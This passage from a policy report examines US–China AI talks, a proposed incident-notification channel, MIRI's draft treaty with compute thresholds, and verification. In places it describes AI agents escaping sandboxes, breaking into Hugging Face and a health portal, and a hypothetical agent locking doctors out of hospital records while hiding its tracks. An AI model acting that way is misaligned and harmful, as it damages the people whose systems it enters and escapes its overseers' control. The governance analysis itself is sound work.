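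Defenders reply that a delay may be enough, and that governments can reduce the danger of escalation by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack. This is persuasive for a huge training site but much less so for a small or hidden one. Beijing could also easily mistake an accident for American sabotage if agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 got into a Chinese laboratory.

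### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

*Against racing to AGI* defines racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. Some Chinese companies have that ambition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is his goal. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Qian warns against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, and Alibaba has commercial reasons to talk about superintelligence because it sells cloud services.

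The AI Plus plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, set targets for how widely people and companies would use AI agents and smart devices, above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but set none for superintelligence. Chinese officials have also warned publicly that AI threatens security and governance, according to The Korea Times. Much of the competition in China's AI industry looks like an ordinary price war. Mint reports that China has more than 1,100 language models and that Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry might stay unprofitable until 2030.

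This doesn't rule out a secret state project, and a company can approach superintelligence while only trying to outsell its competitors. An American pause might also persuade Beijing to start racing because it thought it could win. Still, the evidence that China wants to keep up with the United States is much stronger than the evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence.

How much China's intentions matter depends on the risk. In the original game at p = 2%, America should build even if China is certain to hold, so Chinese intentions make no difference. At p = 20%, a one-in-three chance that China holds is enough to justify America holding too. An American official who believes the risk is 20% therefore cannot justify racing solely on the grounds that China might build.

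## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI development. Since their first official talks on AI in May 2024, they have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to discuss AI's risks, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Each government announced these commitments in its own statements and fact sheets, not in a treaty, so either could abandon them without breaking international law.

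| Meeting | What the governments announced | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | an exchange of views | when they would meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | what counts as control |
| Beijing, May 2026 | a government dialogue on AI | its agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | a November session and an incident channel | which incidents count, who answers, what happens next |
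| Shenzhen, November 2026 | human involvement in major military actions, according to Washington | "major", "involved" and how anyone would check |

### From Geneva to the September summit

President Biden and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the session as "setting up the table" and finds no substantive agreement in the public record.

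Biden and Xi made the nuclear commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. It is the firmest of the commitments, because both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting. It is also narrow, because it requires only that a human make the decision, and a president could still order a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles. Neither country had said it wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons, so neither gave up much. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

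Researchers at Fudan University write that a second round of the Geneva talks did not go ahead as planned after Trump returned to office. Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue.

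A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both governments also said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by it. The same could easily happen with "AI safety" or "human control", which both governments say they favour.

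US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) gives almost no detail about what they discussed. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of these trade talks. The ministry was evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

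Putting AI under the trade talks gives it senior negotiators who can reach both presidents, but a finance ministry can't test a frontier model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In nearly identical terms, the two governments promise a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. A government can keep the first promise just by attending meetings. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also claimed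 that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

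Beijing's published account does not confirm this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi may well have agreed in conversation, but a negotiator could not hold Beijing to Bessent's wording.

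The wording also supports two different rules: one requiring human involvement in "any" military decision, which would bar an army from using a drone that picks its own targets, and one covering only "major" actions, which probably would not. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without requiring a person to approve each target, so Washington would probably prefer the looser rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Even the strict rule would restrict only how armies use AI, so companies could go on making it more capable.

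Trump's remarks were hard to reconcile. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and told reporters they would introduce "joint guardrails". Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026) that the White House did not respond to a request for more information. Trump may mean that each country would write its own rules and coordinate them loosely, which would be compatible with rejecting a global regulator.

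The dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unconfirmed whether the session took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a useful start, since a limit based on tests is impossible if the two countries test for different things.

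Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan on strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The plan could include AI, though neither government has promised that it will. The two leaders are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Britain's proposed G20 compact on AI could also come up. The easiest result to achieve in Miami is probably a written description of how the incident channel works.

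### How an incident channel would work

Imagine an American laboratory is testing an AI agent over a weekend. The agent escapes its sandbox, breaks into a Chengdu hospital's network and, while deleting evidence of the break-in, locks doctors out of their patients' records. The hospital cancels operations. Chinese investigators trace the attack to rented servers in Virginia and have to decide whether the US government is responsible. Tsinghua CISS warns that countries could easily misread an incident like this as intentional escalation. The US government could prevent that by promptly warning China, but only if it knows what has happened.

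**Domestic reporting** therefore has to come first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. Existing rules leave gaps. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it injures or kills somebody, so the laboratory might not have to report the break-in while the hospital was still dealing with it. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but those rules apply mainly to the victims of an attack.

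The laboratory also may not know its agent is responsible. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to establish that its agents had probably carried it out. The channel should therefore work in both directions. If Beijing could ask on Saturday whether any American laboratory was running an agent on those servers, US officials could call the handful of companies that might be running one.

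**A notification threshold** determines which incidents one government must report to the other. Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. In the Chengdu case, Triolo's trigger would require a warning when the agent stole its first password, while Chan's would not require one until the hospital was in trouble.

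An early trigger also produces more alerts. At the rate AISI found in its permissive tests, a laboratory that ran 1,000 similar tests a month would have about 80 incidents, although few would affect Chinese systems. Technical staff from the two governments could exchange minor reports daily and alert senior officials only when an agent enters the systems of a hospital, a power grid or something equally important. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

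The closest precedent is the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Governments then agreed to notify other countries promptly of any accident that might send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border. The United States and China both joined. Radiation is easier to write rules for than AI, because other countries can measure it and work out roughly where it came from, while an attack by an AI agent may look exactly like one by a human hacker.

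Technical staff have to be on duty at all hours, speak both languages and know how to read an agent's logs. They also need someone with the authority to make the laboratory shut the agent down, because a warning is of limited use to the hospital if the attack continues. In the United States, CAISI could do the technical work, but it has no power to order a shutdown. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

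**Protecting secrets** is easier for some parts of the message than others. The hospital needs to know which servers the agent used, when it got in and whether it is still running, but not the model's weights or training methods. It also needs to know which software flaw the agent exploited, and if nobody else has discovered that flaw, the information would help Chinese hackers attack American hospitals. The laboratory could ask the software's maker to fix the flaw first, but this would leave the hospital exposed for longer. Companies will also report less if prosecutors can use every report against them. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

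None of this would let Beijing verify Washington's explanation. An intelligence agency could attack the hospital and blame an escaped AI agent. Sharing some of the agent's logs would make the explanation more believable, and a country that used the same excuse repeatedly would soon lose credibility.

The two governments may also stop talking when they most need to. Their militaries have discussed safety at sea and in the air under an agreement signed in 1998. China suspended those meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the meetings have taken place twice a year since. During the suspension, in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese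 balloon.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren nevertheless recommend learning from the maritime talks. In their view, such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Negotiators could add a promise that the duty officers will keep answering even if political talks stop. Beijing could break that promise too, but it would have to do so openly.

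### What Washington wants

The Trump administration wants to reduce the risk of accidents without giving up any of its lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC, arguing that continued progress by American laboratories was the best defence against attacks using Chinese models. He said that all AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, which is wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, and Australia says an OpenAI agent also breached a government health portal.

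Trump told Fox he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". His administration has accepted talks, warnings and comparisons of testing methods. It appears unwilling to accept anything that slows American companies down or gives an international body authority over them.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that makes it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced AI chips remotely and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, therefore also helped write the restrictions China most wants removed. Having both roles would make it easier for the Treasury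 to trade chip access for limits on AI, but Bessent has given no sign that he wants to. The United States still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, and he expects no change.

### What Beijing wants

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's September call to slow down as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Trump had called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Both governments have since softened their tone, especially Beijing, but neither has said it would accept a slowdown.

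China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November chip rule. In any treaty, China would probably want better access to chips, or at least limits that applied equally to American laboratories.

China also wants a larger role in setting international rules. The German broadcaster DW reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, have signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xi has called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The United States is very unlikely to let a body in Shanghai oversee American companies, but the two governments could cooperate on early warning and emergency response through an incident channel, without the organisation.

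Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared levels of risk instead of fixed red lines. A red line forbids something, such as an AI's ability to copy itself onto other computers without permission. A system of levels could classify that ability as a moderate risk if it worked only in a laboratory test and as a severe risk if it worked against real defences, with stricter precautions at each higher level.

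Risk levels would be easier to negotiate, because neither government would have to promise in advance to stop. They would also help with the incident channel, since the duty officers in Washington and Beijing would need a common way to describe an incident's severity. But unless a level required a halt, a government could agree to all of them and keep building more capable systems. For Liu's approach to lead to a pause or a ban, the highest level would have to require one, and the two sides would then be negotiating a red line again.

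Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes postponing red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides have built some trust, and handling export controls separately. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Both judgements fit the record since Geneva. But confidence-building that takes years would be too slow if Amodei is right that companies can gain only an extra year or two by pacing themselves. Keeping chips out of the talks would also rule out the concession Beijing would value most.

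## Drafting a treaty that both sides could sign

The United States and China could sign anything from a shared list of safety tests to a joint halt on work towards superintelligence. A stronger agreement requires both countries to give up more, and each needs to know more about the work in the other's laboratories before it can rely on the agreement.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What each must be able to check |
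|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | some secrecy about its tests | very little |
| Bans on particular uses | one kind of weapon or tactic | who was behind an attack, after it happens |
| A cap on training compute | larger models | where the chips are and what they are training |
| A halt to work towards superintelligence | larger models and research into better methods | the chips, and what thousands of researchers are doing |

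Shared tests alone would not restrain anyone. The two governments could compare scoring methods while keeping the questions secret, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon includes some of the information needed to build it. The American testing centre has little money for this. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

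In Lima, Biden and Xi committed to keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, which is a ban on a particular use of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Neither country could check in advance that the other would keep this promise, and companies could go on building models capable of such attacks.

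The level of a compute cap determines how much each country has to give up. Suppose the cap equals the largest American training run, and the largest Chinese run is a tenth of that size. At Epoch AI's projected growth of 4.6 times a year, Chinese developers could keep scaling up for about a year and a half before reaching the cap, while American companies would have to stop scaling at once. If the gap were a hundredfold, Chinese developers would have about three years. A cap at the level of China's largest run would put a greater burden on American companies, which could no longer train successors to their best models. A cap below both countries' largest current runs would halt runs of that size in both countries on the same day.

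### What the MIRI draft would limit

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, chose a cap of that last kind. Their paper contains the fullest draft treaty for a halt. The draft has 15 articles, and they call its numbers guesses that negotiators should revise. Members of Congress were among those who had asked the institute for concrete proposals, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

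Article I forbids developing or deploying superintelligence. Article II defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove only the size of a training run.

Article IV sets those limits:

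- **Below 10²² operations**, nobody needs permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, developers must submit their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- **Above 10²⁴**, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.
- **Models that already exist** may keep running, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

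The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The table shows how the draft would treat attempts to repeat some well-known training runs.

| Model | Training compute | Repeating the run today |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3×10²³ | needs both inspectors' approval |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3×10²⁴ | illegal, 3 times the limit |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | about 5×10²⁴ | illegal, 5 times |
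| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10²⁴ | illegal, 8 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10²⁵ | illegal, 21 times |
| Grok 4 | perhaps 5×10²⁶ | illegal, 500 times |

The limit on further training would probably have stopped DeepSeek's R1 as well. DeepSeek spent about 5% as much on the fine-tuning that produced R1 as on V3 itself. If compute was proportional to spending, the fine-tuning took roughly 1.7×10²³ operations, a little over the limit. For small changes, though, the draft is more lenient than the American bill, which would forbid any fine-tuning of a model above its threshold. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a university could fine-tune Llama 3.1-405B on about 4 billion tokens of medical text before it needed approval, and on about 40 billion before it reached the limit.

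Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement. In the long run it would, because its extra chips would no longer produce better models. At first, though, the treaty would preserve that lead. American companies could keep selling models that Chinese companies were six or seven months from matching, and the Chinese companies could never legally catch up. China would probably demand something in return, such as guaranteed access to the American models or permission for one supervised training run to close the gap.

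### Chips and research

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so Article V requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two standard servers, so a third server would put a cluster over the threshold. Many university departments and medium-sized companies would have to register. By contrast, one test in Sanders's data-centre bill starts at 20 megawatts, enough to power roughly 14,000 H100s with their servers and cooling.

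Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared sites and submit the register. They would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are.

Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But a cheat who linked 24 such clusters could reach 10²⁴ in only a month, using about $12 million worth of chips. The draft therefore also forbids linking small clusters, though inspectors would find this much harder to detect than a large data centre.

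Article VI makes a large concession to China that gets little emphasis in the draft. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, which would reverse much of America's export control policy. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need the consent of both the United States and China, so the United States could keep limiting China's ability to make its own chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither the chips nor the equipment.

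Articles VIII and IX of the draft would restrict research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, because such advances would otherwise undermine the compute limit. A party could not fund, teach or publish any work the inspecting body classed as prohibited. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A second invention like it would let a legal run of 10²⁴ operations match an illegal one of 7×10²⁴.

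The ban on publishing is probably the part the United States would find hardest to carry out. The Supreme Court said in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so the ban would face the same free-speech challenge as one in an ordinary statute. The draft's precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before a higher court could decide whether the law was constitutional.

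### Who decides

A technical body with a director-general would run the system day to day. In an emergency the director-general could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could veto the technical body's decisions.

The vetoes address an objection that defeated the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were operating. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved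 the plan by ten votes to none at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet support. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

MIRI's draft also avoids a dispute over who goes first, because both countries would declare their chips within the same 120 days. But the vetoes are a serious weakness. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Each could also stop the council from finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A council of two can't copy that rule exactly, but the draft could let either member order a few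 inspections a year without the other's consent. The draft already caps these inspections at 20 a year in any country.

### What happens after a breach

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions. If the accused were the United States or China, it would veto these measures, and the other side would have to act alone.

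Article XII would allow any party with credible evidence of work towards superintelligence to use sabotage, seizure or military strikes to stop that work, normally after trying sanctions. The party would have to publish its reasons and stop when the danger ended, and the other parties would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former enemies.

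A threat like this might deter a small country. It is much less believable between two nuclear powers, because no government would accept missile strikes on its data centres just because it had signed a promise to do so years earlier. The article also cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and most governments would not count a training run as an armed attack.

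Negotiators could add milder responses that don't need the council's consent. If China blocked an inspection, for example, the United States could suspend Chinese inspectors' access to its own sites, then stop approving chip sales and, after a fixed period, resume training at a stated level. China would have the same rights. Each step would hurt the violator, and either government could reverse it within days if the dispute turned out to be a misunderstanding.

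### How a country leaves

The draft has no end date. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", wording found in many arms treaties. But before leaving, it would have to hand over or destroy all its registered clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The United States would have to give up hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make the right to withdraw hard to use.

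The rule is this harsh because a government that left with its chips intact could have a forbidden model within a week. On the figures in the first section, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about three days to reach 10²⁵ operations. Arms treaties could offer easier exits because building missiles takes years. Scher and colleagues mention some less drastic alternatives, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, but engineers have not yet built one that a determined state could not defeat.

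Earlier treaties ended in three main ways:

- **Withdrawal.** The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept American and Soviet defences against missiles very small. President Bush wanted to build larger ones against countries like North Korea. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.
- **Accusations of cheating.** The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 led the two countries to destroy 2,692 missiles. The United States left in 2019, saying that Russia had tested and deployed a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build as many as it liked.
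- **Expiry.** New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

Two of these treaties suffered because of countries that had not signed them, and the same could happen to an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. New START shows the risk of a fixed end date, which may arrive when the governments are barely speaking. But a fixed date would make signing easier, and negotiators could reduce the risk by having the treaty renew automatically unless one side objects.

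### Other texts on the table

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and forbid AI that improves other AI or can break out of its developers' control. Governments would also set up a joint laboratory to do advanced research under strict conditions and share the results. A 20-year term gives companies a clearer end date than "until it is safe", but it could expire before researchers had worked out how to make superintelligence safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets a lower threshold and would delay even human-level AI until governments were confident they could control it.

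The Global Call for AI Red Lines requests a treaty but does not draft one. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, asking governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026. It gives examples, such as AI that copies itself without permission or controls nuclear weapons, but leaves the choice to governments. Leaving the choice open helped it attract signatures from people who would disagree over the list. Less than four weeks before the deadline, the United States and China had not agreed on any red line for AI development.

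Britain is seeking something milder. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles:

- people stay in control of AI systems and can intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
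- independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks;
- AI benefits the public.

Andy Burnham's plan for a global AI agreement does not aim to stop AI development, as the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan points out. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that his government will seek the agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, says Burnham is presenting Britain as an honest broker.

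It is unclear how soon other governments will see details. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Burnham will outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida this month. But the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, says he will probably avoid any substantial move there and begin private talks instead. It also says few people know what form the compact will take.

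The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text it disliked. G20 declarations are not legally binding, but they can still be useful. The Politico analysis compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's work on financial regulation when Britain last led the group. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, cannot enforce its standards, but many countries wrote them into their own banking rules. AISI plans to publish draft technical standards before the Florida meeting, and these could spread the same way.

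The timetable is a bigger problem than the legal form. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the 2027 summit to act. At the growth rates used earlier, the largest training runs will have about 14 times today's effective compute by the summit.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the foreign-policy clause of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would commit the United States to preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world", but the clause can't force a president to negotiate. If the bill passed, the United States would have renounced superintelligence before the talks began, so it could not offer that concession in exchange for a Chinese promise. It could still offer chips, and its own law would make an American promise more believable.

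| Text | Line it draws | Who would enforce it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ operations, plus research limits | United States and China | no end date |
| *A Narrow Path* | no superintelligence, no AI that improves AI | new international bodies | 20 years |
| Red Lines call | left to governments | left to governments | agreement by end of 2026 |
| Manchester compact | none so far | undecided | November 2027 |
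| Foreign-policy clause of the bill | no superintelligence anywhere | the US president | none |

### Two countries first, or many

Two governments can agree on a text much faster than 20 can, and the United States and China could stop most frontier development between them. MIRI's draft therefore begins with those two and lets other countries join later. The council could amend the agreement without the new members' votes, and they could only recommend changes. France or India might well refuse to put its data centres under rules that the United States and China can rewrite.

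The **Non-Proliferation Treaty**, which took effect in 1970, shows how much an unequal bargain can achieve. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the rest gave up the right to acquire them. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, and far fewer countries have the bomb than many people expected in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty is still a success, but a superintelligence treaty that failed to restrain as many countries could end in disaster.

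An AI treaty could offer its members more immediate benefits. Under MIRI's draft, only members could buy AI chips freely or run large clusters. Poorer countries that own few chips would gain little from this, so the United States and China might also guarantee them cheap access to approved models for hospitals, schools and farms. Running existing models would not break the training limits. Giving a few other countries a council seat, perhaps in rotation, would reduce the two powers' control but make the treaty easier to accept.

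Taiwan needs separate treatment. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, yet Beijing would not sign an agreement that recognised Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a solution used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States.

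### Getting American consent

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which is 67 in a full Senate. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban by 80 votes to 19, the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. Approval has since become harder to win. In 1999 senators rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests, 51 to 48, and in 2010 New START passed by only 71 to 26. An AI treaty would need many Republican votes even if Democrats controlled the Senate.

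A president could avoid a Senate vote by making an **executive agreement**, but the next president could abandon it just as quickly. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without asking the Senate for consent, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. China would be unwise to dismantle a laboratory in return for a promise that might last only until the next American election. A 1961 law also requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States accepts significant limits on its armaments. That law might cover military AI models, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers commercial ones.

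The best compromise may be an agreement that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary majorities, although opponents in the Senate could still insist on 60 votes. Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for the first limits on offensive missiles from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Even a treaty would usually need Congress to pass a law before courts could enforce it against companies. Passing that law together with the agreement would show Beijing that American companies had to obey.

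The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies China's important treaties and is very unlikely to reject one that Xi has signed. If the two leaders agreed, the remaining political obstacles would therefore be mostly American. The leaders have not come close to agreeing, and in the July version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist.

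### Whether the old conditions hold

American and Soviet negotiators succeeded when the two sides were roughly equal, both were frightened, and they could count what they were limiting. Each condition holds only partly for AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces before they agreed to SALT. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles and the United States had more bombers and warheads, so neither could expect to win the arms race by continuing it. In AI, China is only months behind the United States in models but much further behind in chips. Unequal countries can still agree if each gives up something different. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But a country that thinks it is about to win has less reason to bargain, and some American officials think this about the United States.

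**Shared fear** helped produce the 1963 test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war ten months earlier, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. The closest AI equivalent is the attack on Hugging Face, after which Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other of incidents but not to limit anything. The attack frightened experts more than the public, and it killed no one. A worse incident might create more shared fear, though each government could also blame the other for it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first incident bad enough to frighten both governments might also kill everyone.

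Satellites could photograph and count missile silos, so SALT set enforceable limits on missile launchers. Each side then fitted several warheads to a single missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads within the limits. A cap on compute has the same flaw, because better methods get more capability from each operation. Chips are also harder to count than silos, and nearly all of them have ordinary commercial uses. Copies of a finished model are even harder to count, since a spy can put one on a few hard drives.

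The test ban also shows that negotiators can reach a deal even when they can't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to detect underground tests, and the Soviets offered no more than three. They left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the ones they could detect from a distance. An AI treaty could similarly start with training runs in the largest data centres and leave small clusters and research for later. This would slow the projects closest to superintelligence under present methods, though it would not stop a determined cheat. The final test ban talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, partly because the governments had been arguing over drafts for five years.

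## Checking that each side keeps the agreement

Neither the United States nor China would limit its AI development for long on the other's word alone. Before relying on a treaty, each would want the other to declare its chips and data centres. It would then want to confirm the declarations, find out what the declared chips were computing, and look for undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in much the same way. How hard these checks are depends mostly on how small a forbidden training run can be.

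### The size of a forbidden run

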